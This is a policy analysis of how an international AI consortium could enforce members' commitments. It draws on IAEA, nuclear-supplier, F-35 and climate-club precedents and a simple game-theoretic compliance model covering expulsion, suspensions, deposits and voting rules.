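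A government can reasonably want this freedom. Nobody could have written complete rules for Mythos before knowing what it could do, and a fixed procedure might have been too slow if the danger had been as serious as officials feared. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Discretion also gives other states a reason to reduce their dependence. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney responded to the shutdown by calling on Canada to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Shortly before the order, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and the European Commission had presented measures to support European AI. The shutdown strengthened the case for both. If they succeed,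 offering or withholding access will give Washington less leverage to get other states to accept inspections or export controls.

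## What did earlier technology-sharing bodies do about rule-breakers?

No AI consortium has yet had to punish a member, so the best evidence about rule-breaking comes from older technology-sharing arrangements. The AI proposals borrow most from nuclear energy, and Belfield also borrows from the F-35 fighter programme. Iraq, North Korea and Iran broke nuclear commitments while receiving nuclear aid. India gained nuclear trade without accepting the usual commitments, and Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme after buying Russian missiles.

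### What the IAEA can take away

Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem, and must tell all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut or suspend aid to the state and ask for the return of materials and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference, in which every member has a seat, can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by two-thirds of the votes cast.

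The Statute does not provide for expulsion. A member can leave by giving written notice, but it still owes that year's dues and remains bound by the agreements on projects for which it received help.

The IAEA cannot impose trade sanctions itself, as Wasil and colleagues stress, but its Board can stop nuclear aid without asking the Security Council. In *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat describe the agency's own penalties as suspending, ending or withdrawing nuclear assistance. Their effect therefore depends on how much the offender values that assistance.

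The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask a state to return equipment, but it cannot take back knowledge it has shared. By 2009 its aid programme was paying for about 1,600 people a year to study nuclear subjects abroad, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO. The agency did not systematically check whether these people later worked on peaceful programmes.

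### Aid without good standing

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the IAEA's aid as something members receive in exchange for staying in good standing and meeting their safeguards obligations. The agency's Statute sets a narrower condition, under which a state that wants help with a project must accept safeguards on the project and promise not to use it for military purposes. The Statute does not require the state to open the rest of its nuclear activities or to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was written after the agency was founded.

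In practice, a country's access to aid depended very little on its non-proliferation record. In 2007 the programme spent about $93 million in 122 countries and territories, or roughly $760,000 each on average. GAO found that 17 of the recipients had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and 62 had not brought into force the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. India, Israel and Pakistan, none of which had joined the treaty, received $24.6 million between 1997 and 2007. In November 2008 the Board approved a study for a nuclear power plant in Syria while the agency was investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor.

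Recipients could also avoid paying. In 2007, 47 member states gave nothing to the aid fund and another 15 gave less than their expected share, yet many of them still received help. Intelsat automatically suspended the rights of members that fell three months behind in their payments.

The official in charge of the programme told the auditors that it had "no good countries" and "no bad countries". A reasonable argument for this policy is that aid on easy terms may persuade many governments to accept the inspection system as a whole, even if it does little to make any one of them obey. American officials said that paying the full US share helped maintain international support for the agency, including its inspections.

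Donors also had trouble telling which projects were dangerous. American experts reviewed 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006, but had only the title for 97% of them. They identified some risk of weapons proliferation in 43, and the agency approved 34 of those.

Researchers disagree about whether civil nuclear aid brings states closer to a bomb. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This may be partly because governments already interested in weapons ask for this kind of aid. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' capacity to build weapons. Both could be right, since Brown and Kaplow studied whether states seek weapons and Hymans studied their ability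 to build them.

### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s while building a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, recalls that the International Atomic Energy Agency consistently rated Iraq's cooperation as "exemplary", which was accurate for the sites its inspectors visited.

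Iraq lost its aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because it invaded Kuwait, not because it broke safeguards rules. On 6 August 1990, four days after the invasion, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that stopped the agency's projects in Iraq. The agency found Iraq non-compliant more than eleven months later. IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes what happened in between. After Iraq lost the war, the Council ordered it to reveal its nuclear activities. In April 1991 Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare. In June its officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed equipment, but the inspectors had photographs. Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme on 7 July, and the agency's Board condemned it on 18 July.

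The inspectors went on to dismantle the programme, so Iraq kept less than any of the other offenders. They could do so only because a military coalition had defeated Iraq, and an AI consortium could not count on such a defeat if the offender were a large state.

The agency has since learned to look beyond what governments declare. Krawec explains that it now compares states' own reports with the results of inspections and with outside information, such as news, scientific papers and commercial announcements. She assesses 24 of its tools for use with AI and discusses three in detail:

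- **A database of public information.** The agency's version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check it by hand. Krawec considers an AI version highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without any government's consent.
- **Voluntary reporting.** AI companies could publish more about their computing use, safety tests and known cases of misuse. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible, since it depends on their willingness.
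- **Inventories of hardware.** Companies would give a central authority a confidential list of all the equipment in each data centre. Krawec gives this low feasibility for now because no such authority exists.

A consortium that trades chips for inspection would need the inventories most. But the inventories would miss anything undeclared, as the early inspections in Iraq did, so inspectors would have to check them against other evidence, such as shipping records and thermal satellite images of data centres.

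### North Korea leaves twice

North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 it refused them access to two sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board found it in breach on 1 April. The Security Council voted in May "to invite" it to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

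The penalty followed a further violation in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from a reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer establish how much plutonium it had made. On 10 June, 14 months after its first finding, the Board suspended all non-medical aid. North Korea left the agency three days later. IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) states that the safeguards agreement remained in force, but in practice North Korea decided what the inspectors could see.

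That October, under the Agreed Framework, the United States undertook to arrange nuclear power plants for North Korea with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil. This was much more valuable than the aid North Korea had lost. In return, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under the agency's supervision. The deal could look like a reward for cheating, but it was well designed in one respect. The suppliers could stop the oil shipments, and North Korea would receive the key nuclear components only after it had fully complied with its safeguards agreement.

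The plutonium freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the suppliers stopped delivering oil from December. According to IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on 22 December and ordered the inspectors to leave on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted the days of notice it had already given in 1993.

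In April 1993, the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency first found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council expressed "concern". The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme thirteen and a half years later, in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea never received the promised power plants, but it kept its own reactor, plutonium and expertise.

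Both cut-offs led North Korea to restrict or expel inspectors within weeks. If a state admits inspectors mainly to receive a benefit, withdrawing that benefit as a penalty also removes its main reason to admit them, and the benefit's providers may then know less about the state than before.

### Iran loses ten projects

Iran accepted comprehensive safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) dates the agency's investigation of secret Iranian activities to 2002. The IAEA Board found Iran in breach in September 2005, but the agency did not restrict its aid until February 2007. By then the Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and had limited the kinds of help the agency could give. The Board approved the cuts on 8 March, almost a year and a half after it found Iran in breach.

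World Nuclear News' *IAEA cuts Iran technical aid* reports that the IAEA's Board was divided. The United States and France wanted deeper cuts, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that includes Iran, opposed them. Jahn's *UN Nuclear Agency Suspends Iran Aid* (2007) reports that only Iraq and North Korea had been punished with an aid suspension before.

The IAEA cut only some of its technical help to Iran. Its paper *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) lists 55 projects in which Iran took part or could take part. It recommends that 33 continue, that 10 stop, and that the agency judge each activity in the other 12 separately. Iran kept help with cancer treatment, foot-and-mouth disease and the safety of its Bushehr power station. It lost projects on planning future nuclear power plants and setting up a nuclear technology centre.

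Cutting only part of Iran's aid was a sensible way to protect patients and farmers, but it was hardly a deterrent. Iran had received $15.6 million from the agency over eleven years, or about $1.4 million a year. It was willing to spend far more than that on enrichment, and it continued enriching rather than stop to save a few training courses.

Much heavier economic sanctions later helped bring about the 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections, and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for a while and then gradually abandoned them. Wasil concludes that changes of political leadership can undermine such agreements. A conditional benefit also depends on the giver continuing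 to provide it while the recipient complies, and the agency could not make the United States do so.

### The suppliers make an exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed largely in response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate their rules. From 1992 the group required most customers to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would not accept this condition.

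In September 2008 the group exempted India. It decided by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others held out for stricter terms but gave way under strong American pressure. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and several exporters hoped to sell it reactors.

India did agree to separate its civil and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, and continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be. India kept its weapons, and the other eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors. Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none, and that India had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. Critics replied that imported uranium for power stations would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs.

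The exemption also weakened what the treaty offered other states. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Control Regimes* (2010) observes that nuclear cooperation with India raised questions about what benefits the treaty still offered. India kept its nuclear weapons and got much the same access to nuclear trade as states that had given up theirs to gain it. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty, and argued that an earlier deal covered them.

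India had broken no treaty obligation in 2008, so its case differs from that of a member that broke the rules. The suppliers relaxed their own condition because they valued India as a customer. An AI consortium would be tempted to do the same if a large chip buyer refused full inspection but offered partial inspection, a big market and help against a common rival.

### Turkey loses its fighters

Turkey joined the development of the F-35 in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. Turkish companies also made more than 900 of its parts, including sections of the fuselage, landing gear components and cockpit displays.

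In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that its radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and warned repeatedly that Turkey could not have both. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme five days later. The penalty came about a year and a half after the purchase agreement, but the United States had used that time to try to change Turkey's mind.

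Turkey formally accepted its first F-35 in 2018, but its jets stayed in the United States, where its pilots were training, and never went to Turkey. The US Air Force later bought eight jets intended for Turkey. Turkey said it had already paid $1.4 billion towards the programme, and the Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would lose more than $9 billion in future work. Turkey still had the S-400 six years later.

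Excluding Turkey also cost the other partners money. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding new suppliers. It first planned to stop using Turkish parts by March 2020, but then let existing contracts run until 2022 to avoid further disruption. Turkish companies therefore kept earning money from the programme for more than two years after the announcement, even though it would not sell Turkey any aircraft.

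Turkey's removal from the F-35 program was the fastest and most severe of the five penalties, largely because the United States controlled the aircraft and wanted to act. No partner could have removed the United States in the same way. The threat of exclusion still failed to deter Turkey, which knew what it stood to lose and bought Russian S-400 missiles anyway, perhaps because its leaders did not believe the threat or valued independence from Washington more. A junior partner in a US-led AI project might make the same choice.

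### Weaker agreements

Wasil and colleagues compare the IAEA with four other sets of security agreements, most of which had even more trouble with violators. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can suspend a member's rights, and it suspended Syria's in April 2021 because Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The Security Council could have ordered harsher measures but never did, because Russia protected Syria there.

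The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, cannot expel a member. It decides by consensus, and Russia has blocked updates to the list of controlled goods. Other members have responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement. If an AI chip agreement needed unanimity to add new chips to its list, one member's objection could leave the list outdated within a year or two.

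The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed over 50,000 people. The other members learned the programme's extent only from defectors.

The START treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on each side's ability to respond in kind. Russia stopped inspections of its nuclear forces in August 2022, and the following June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before.

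### What carries over to AI

| State | Benefit | Breach or unmet condition | Time until it lost the benefit | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Nuclear aid and trade | Secret weapons programme | Aid ended 11 months before the finding, because of the Kuwait invasion | Very little, after defeat in war |
| North Korea | Nuclear aid, later fuel oil and promised reactors | Hid plutonium and blocked inspectors | 14 months from the first finding to the aid cut | Reactor, plutonium and expertise |
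| Iran | Nuclear aid | Undeclared nuclear activities | About 17 months from finding to cut | Most projects and its enrichment programme |
| India | Nuclear trade | Refused full safeguards | Suppliers waived the condition | Weapons and eight uninspected reactors |
| Turkey | F-35 jets and contracts | Bought the S-400 | Five days after delivery | The S-400, and some contracts until 2022 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency's penalties were slow mainly because governments had to agree on them. CERN, which is also governed by its member states, ended its cooperation with Russia 33 months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An AI consortium with a board like the nuclear agency's would be slow for the same reason, even if its engineers could switch off a model in seconds. Bernard Baruch's demand for swift and certain punishment addressed this problem, but none of these bodies adopted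 it.

The benefits at stake in these cases may not be comparable in size to frontier AI access. Agency aid was worth so little to Iran that its loss is almost no guide to how a government would respond to losing frontier AI. Turkey's case is a better guide because modern fighters and billions of dollars in contracts were at stake, but it is only one case.

Turkey's experience as a supplier has limited relevance to the most important chokepoint states. The Pentagon could replace Turkish parts in about three years for the price of a few jets. Nobody could replace Taiwan's chip factories or the Netherlands' chipmaking machines that quickly, so a consortium would find it much harder to expel either country.

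The greatest difference is in what an offender can keep using. A typical nuclear power station replaces about a third of its fuel every year or two, and a fighter constantly needs parts and software updates. A supplier can therefore put pressure on a customer long after the sale, though this pressure has limits. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station, France took over, followed later by China and Russia. Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some flying for four decades without official American parts.

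A government that has copied a model's weights can keep using them without being resupplied. Asking for them back, as the IAEA can do with materials, would be useless, because the government could return one copy and hide another, and no inspector could prove that it had deleted them all. If members use the model through an API instead, the weights stay with the provider, much as Turkey's jets never left the United States.

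## When does losing access deter a member from shirking?

A member has reason to keep its promises if it expects to lose more by breaking them than it saves. The threat of losing access did not deter Iran, which had too little nuclear aid to lose, India, whose suppliers waived their own condition, or Turkey, which gave up its fighters for a Russian missile system. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, can show how a member's decision depends on the size of the loss, the chance of suffering it and the burden of the duties.

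### One member's choice

Suppose that each year access is worth *b* to a member and its duties cost *c*. (In the ten-state example, *b* was the safety a state gained from its own effort.) A member that shirks gets the access and avoids the cost. Each year, the other members have a chance *p* of catching it and expelling it permanently. An expelled member has no duties and keeps a share *r* of the benefit, perhaps because it has copied a model or found another supplier. A government values a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit now, so if *d* is 0.9, it values 10 units next year as much as 9 units now.

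A member that always complies gets *b* − *c* every year, which is worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. The value of shirking, *S*, is this year's benefit plus what follows. With chance *p* the state drops to *rb* a year forever, and otherwise it starts the next year in the same position:

*S* = *b* + *d*[*p* × *rb*/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*S*]

Solving for *S* gives *b*(1 − *d* + *dpr*)/[(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *dp*)]. Compliance is at least as good as shirking when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) is no smaller than this, which simplifies to:

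*c*/*b* ≤ *dp*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*)

The right-hand side is the largest share of the benefit of access that a self-interested member will spend on its duties. The table gives this share for *d* = 0.9 and shows what a member would do if access were worth 10 units a year and its duties cost 4.

| Chance of punishment (*p*) | Share kept (*r*) | Limit on *c*/*b* | Value of complying | Value of shirking | Choice |
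|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 60 | 35 | Comply |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 60 | 62 | Shirk |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 60 | 84 | Shirk |

In the last row, better policing would hardly help. Even if the other members caught every shirker within a year, the limit would rise only to 0.18. Expulsion would leave a state better off, since it would get 8 units a year without any duties, while a loyal member would get 6.

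The limit also depends on how far ahead a government looks. If *d* falls to 0.5, the limit in the first row drops from 0.65 to about 0.27. A government might be this impatient if it faced an election soon, or if it expected AGI within two years and thought that whoever built it could then ignore the consortium.

### What an expelled state keeps

Copied weights raise *r* the most, which is why O'Keefe worries about recipients that defect and keep what they were given. But old models lose value as better ones appear. Suppose an expelled state keeps 80% of its benefit in the first year, and that share then halves every year. Averaged over time at *d* = 0.9, *r* is about 0.15. If the share instead falls by a tenth each year, the average is 0.42. A consortium that keeps releasing much better models can therefore deter members that already hold old ones, provided those members care about keeping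 up.

Stockpiled chips lose value in the same way. However, a state that plans to cheat can stock up first and choose when to cheat, so *r* will be higher for that state than for an average member. Belfield discusses limiting this by selling chips with slow connections to one another. Such chips could still run models but would be hard to combine into a large training cluster.

Other suppliers also raise *r*. Oil exporters are a useful comparison because they can attract foreign investment and reach foreign markets without promising much in return. Voeten and a co-author found that the more states depend on oil exports, the less likely they are to join intergovernmental organisations or accept binding arbitration of investment disputes. The pattern remained when they excluded the Middle East. A state with cheap electricity and ample money for data centres may be in a similar position, since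 several AI suppliers will want its business.

### The chance of being punished

The probability *p* is the chance that inspectors find a breach multiplied by the chance that member governments then act on it. If inspectors find a breach in eight years out of ten but member governments act on only one finding in eight, *p* is 0.1. Even perfect inspection would raise *p* only to 0.125 if governments acted no more often.

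Governments seldom suspend one another from international bodies. Good Authority's *Good to know: Exiting an international organization* counts 101 suspensions across 534 organisations between 1939 and 2022. Almost 70% followed coups, unfair elections or other attacks on democracy, so only about thirty had other causes. Fear of suspension may have deterred some members from misbehaving, so the low count doesn't prove that the threat is ineffective. But states with powerful regional allies, oil or large economies were significantly less likely to be suspended, which suggests that members protect useful offenders.

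### When punishment hurts the punishers

States can try to enforce an agreement by cooperating only as long as everyone else does. In the ten-state example, each state gets 7 units a year when all ten enforce the rule. A state that shirks gets 9 units that year, but the other nine could respond by never enforcing the rule again, leaving everyone with nothing from then on. At *d* = 0.9, a patient state would rather have 7 units a year, worth 70 in total, than 9 units once.

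But the nine would each get 6 units a year if they ignored the shirker and carried on, and they would have to give that up to punish it. A shirker that expects them to back down won't be deterred. Nordhaus argues that such punishments work badly in large groups because they "punish the punishers".

According to Nordhaus, a successful club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply. In his climate model, a modest tariff meets this condition because it brings money to the countries that impose it. Suppose all the other rich countries have joined a climate club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year if the club had no tariff on outsiders, but would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off if the club imposed a 4% tariff.

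The tariff stops working when members' obligations become too expensive. At a target price of $100 a ton, most countries in the model would rather pay the tariff than join, unless the tariff is among the highest. At medium tariffs, so few join that the average carbon price is lower than under a $50 target. An AI consortium could likewise demand so much inspection and export control that most states stay out, even though they would have accepted lighter obligations.

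Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate against a climate club's trade sanctions. Hagen and Schneider, in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, find that if outsiders do retaliate, sanctions improve cooperation only when the club is already large, with both Europe and the United States as members, and can damage cooperation when it is smaller. In later work, summarised in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, they add that the threat of sanctions can help keep members in a club that is already global.

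Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) are more optimistic in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, although their model also lets outsiders retaliate with tariffs. In it, a club started by the EU and the United States could get every country to accept a carbon price of $53 a ton. If China were also a founder, the price could rise to $89, and the club would achieve 68% of the emissions cuts possible under ideal global carbon pricing. Tariffs on the carbon in imports would achieve almost nothing if countries could not escape them by changing policy.

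Both groups find that a consortium's founding members matter a great deal. In the compliance model, each important supplier that joins lowers *r*, so the consortium can ask more of its members. For AI chips, five governments could be enough if they included Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States.

Cutting off a shirking member costs a supplier little while chips and computing are scarce, because it can sell the member's share to someone else for nearly the same price. In a glut, each supplier would lose revenue by cutting the member off and would be more tempted to leave the punishment to others.

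### Members that nobody can afford to expel

The remaining members benefit from expelling a member only if the better discipline among them is worth more than what that member contributed. They can easily spare a small country that only buys chips. The Netherlands would be harder to lose because it is home to ASML, the only company that can make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

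Suppose Dutch officials let restricted machines reach a country under embargo. If the other members cut off Dutch access to frontier models, the Dutch government could hold up ASML's exports, and chipmakers would struggle to expand or replace their production lines. The Dutch would also suffer, since ASML has very few customers for its best machines. Neither side would want to start this fight, and Dutch officials would know it. Their *p* and the limit on *c*/*b* would therefore both be close to zero, however much the Netherlands valued its access.

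A penalty that doesn't interrupt the supply of the machines would be more credible. The other members could withhold the Dutch share of the consortium's profits or suspend the Dutch vote. Withholding profits would be a weaker punishment than expulsion, but the others would gain from imposing it, as they would from Nordhaus's tariff.

The United States is even harder to deter. If it left a consortium, it would keep its own AI companies and most of its data centres, so *r* might be 0.95. Even with *p* at 0.5, it would accept only duties whose burden is less than about 4% of its benefit. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that the leading AI power may eventually be able to break almost any promise with little loss to itself, which would push *r* towards 1.

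The United States has also shown that it is willing to leave international bodies. In January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw from 66 institutions, six of them formal intergovernmental organisations. Good Authority points out that it was staying in those where it has the most power, such as NATO and the World Bank. It might value a consortium it led for the same reason, but its power there would also protect it from punishment.

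A consortium might not survive if the United States left. Von Borzyskowski and a co-author studied withdrawals from 532 organisations and found that losing a founding member can make an organisation end sooner. Losing an economically powerful member seems, if anything, to help an organisation survive, often because the organisation reforms or the member returns. The United States would probably be both a founder and the most powerful member, so these findings don't clearly predict what would happen if it left.

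The United States could not quickly replace Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines, so by that measure its *r* is low for at least a few years. The suppliers could make real demands of it if they acted together, but each depends on American protection and would have good reason to let another make those demands first. *After UAE Departure* illustrates what often happens with a valuable member.

The United Arab Emirates was one of the most productive members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and by 2019 analysts were reporting that it pumped markedly more than its quota allowed. *After UAE Departure, What's Next for OPEC?* recounts that the country had long been unhappy with the limits before it left in 2026.

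### Duties that inspectors cannot see

A promise not to train models above a threshold is fairly easy to check, and inspectors will rarely accuse an innocent state of breaking it. A promise to police smugglers is harder to check, because inspectors can find out that smuggled chips passed through a port, but not how hard the customs officers tried to stop them.

Suppose that a large shipment gets through and comes to light in half of all years if a state makes no effort, and in 30% of years if it tries hard. If the consortium expels a state whenever this happens, it will punish many honest members. Let *q* be the yearly chance that it punishes a member that is doing its duty. The condition for compliance becomes:

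*c*/*b* ≤ *d*(*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*)/(1 − *d* + *dp*)

With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, the limit is 0.26, compared with 0.65 when the consortium makes no mistakes. The mistakes mean that effort improves a state's chances of keeping access only slightly, so effort is worth less. Judging several years together would reduce the mistakes but delay the punishment.

It would be better for members to promise actions that others can count than to promise effort. A state could agree to search a set number of shipments, share its customs records and admit foreign officers to its main ports. It might still search the wrong shipments on purpose, so a chip registry would help by showing where missing chips were last recorded.

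Research on shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems suggests that how well they are managed depends partly on whom the inspectors answer to. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to characterise communities that had managed such resources well for a long time. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles against 77 cases. Management succeeded in 27 of 28 cases where the monitors were users of the resource or accountable to them, compared with 2 of 10 where they were not.

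These are correlations in a small sample, and causation can run the other way. One study of Indian villages found more guards and fines where forests were in poor condition, apparently because villagers hired guards to save those forests. The correlations still support using inspectors who report to all members rather than inspectors employed by one powerful state.

### Smaller penalties that members will impose

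Another of Ostrom's principles is that penalties should start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the offence. The evidence for it is weaker. Among the cases that Cox and colleagues could classify, 13 of the 20 with graduated penalties succeeded, and 4 of the 16 without them did. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had all adopted graduated penalties, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

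Some critics doubt that sanctions hold such communities together. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time reaching a consensus on water use, and relied on family ties, shared work and church groups. Rival governments have far fewer such ties, so this objection probably matters less for an AI consortium. But that difference is also a reason to be careful about applying lessons from villages to governments.

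In a laboratory experiment reported in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) had participants share a resource under either strict penalties or graduated ones, which depended on a person's past offences. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The experiment also provided some support for the idea that penalties work better when participants choose them.

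The compliance model shows what a consortium gives up by being lenient. Suppose that it suspends a shirker for a fixed time and then restores full access, after which the state may shirk again. This is realistic, since almost 80% of suspended states return to the same organisation. With *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, the limits are:

| Penalty | Yearly chance that members catch the shirker and impose it | Limit on *c*/*b* |
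|---|---|---|
| Permanent expulsion | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Five-year suspension | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Permanent expulsion | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Two-year suspension | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| One-year suspension | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If governments are equally willing to impose any penalty, the harshest one deters best. But they may well hesitate to expel an ally permanently. A five-year suspension that they would impose half the time deters more than an expulsion that they would impose one time in ten, and a two-year suspension imposed half the time deters about as much as the expulsion. A mistaken suspension also does less harm than a mistaken expulsion, and a suspended state has a reason to keep admitting inspectors if doing so restores its access.

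If a consortium punished a first offence with a one-year suspension and a second with expulsion, a state whose duties offset 40% of its benefit would shirk until the others caught it once, and then comply. These penalties may be acceptable for late reports or a few untracked chips, but they would be reckless for a forbidden training run or the transfer of weights to an outsider, where one offence could do most of the damage. The first penalty therefore has to depend on how serious the breach is, and should be light only if the state can put the breach right.

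### Instalments and deposits

Delivering benefits in stages, such as chips in small batches, keeps *r* low as long as another instalment is always due. But members must take on their duties early and trust the consortium to provide most of the benefits later. If access is worth only 3 units in the first years and the duties impose a burden of 4, a cautious government may never join.

A deposit can deter a state even when *r* is high. In the third row of the first table, where an expelled state keeps 80% of its benefit, a member would comply if it would forfeit a deposit of about 29 units on expulsion. This assumes that the deposit earns enough interest to compensate the member for waiting to get it back. If access were worth $10 billion a year, the deposit would be $29 billion, which few poor countries could pay at the start. The consortium could instead hold back part of each member's yearly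 profits, but at 3 units a year the fund would take about ten years to fill, and it would deter little in the meantime.

Someone must also hold the deposits and decide who gets them after a breach. If they go to the other members, those members have a reason to punish, which helps counter the reluctance that keeps *p* low, but they also have a reason to convict an innocent state. Nordhaus describes a similar danger, which he calls "stab-in-the-back" instability, when a majority can divide gains as it likes. If three regions share 300 units equally, each gets 100, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Sending forfeited deposits to an outside cause, such as disease control, would remove the incentive to convict innocent states, but also the reward for punishing real offenders.

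A deposit would be most useful for deterring the leading AI power, because that member's *r* is so high. That member is also the best able to refuse to pay a deposit, or to seize it back if the money is in its own banks.

### Automatic penalties and votes without the accused

An automatic penalty takes effect without governments having to agree on it, as when Intelsat suspended members that were three months behind on their payments. It suits violations that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as an unpaid bill or an inspector refused entry, but governments can reasonably dispute whether a state made a real effort to stop smugglers.

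Even without an automatic rule, governments can act quickly when they agree. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion of Ukraine began. Völkerrechtsblog's *The question of expelling recalcitrant member states* objects that the Council's procedure gives the accused state no chance to respond and no right of appeal. An AI consortium could pause a member's access at once, with an exemption for hospitals that depended on the model, and hold a hearing within a few weeks. If the member used the model through an API, access would be easy to restore.

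A powerful member may still be able to stop an automatic system. World Trade Organization dispute rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States disabled this system by blocking appointments to its appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear new cases.

If a penalty requires a vote, the accused member should not have one. General treaty law already excludes the offender from such decisions. The European Parliament's *Suspension and expulsion of states from international organisations* (2023) explains that the other parties to a broken treaty may suspend or end it in their relations with the defaulting state, but only by unanimous agreement. A single other party can therefore block the penalty. If nine other members each had a 90% chance of supporting a penalty, and decided independently, all nine would agree only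 39% of the time. If only six of the nine had to agree, the penalty would pass 99% of the time.

Allies don't decide independently, so four friends of the accused could block a penalty that needed six of the nine votes. *Credible Commitments?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's study of suspensions from 1980 to 2010, found that voting rules and an organisation's size can create veto points that make suspensions less common. A large consortium that wanted a credible threat would need to limit the number of states that could block a penalty.

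A consortium could also let a judge or small panel decide whether a member has shirked. In experiments by Fehr and colleagues, groups that elected a judge to handle punishment reached high levels of cooperation, and almost nobody was punished for cooperating. Participants could move between groups, and the more cooperative ones moved first, which probably helped. But a consortium member that supplies chipmaking machines could respond to a ruling by cutting off the supply, which no participant in the experiments could do.
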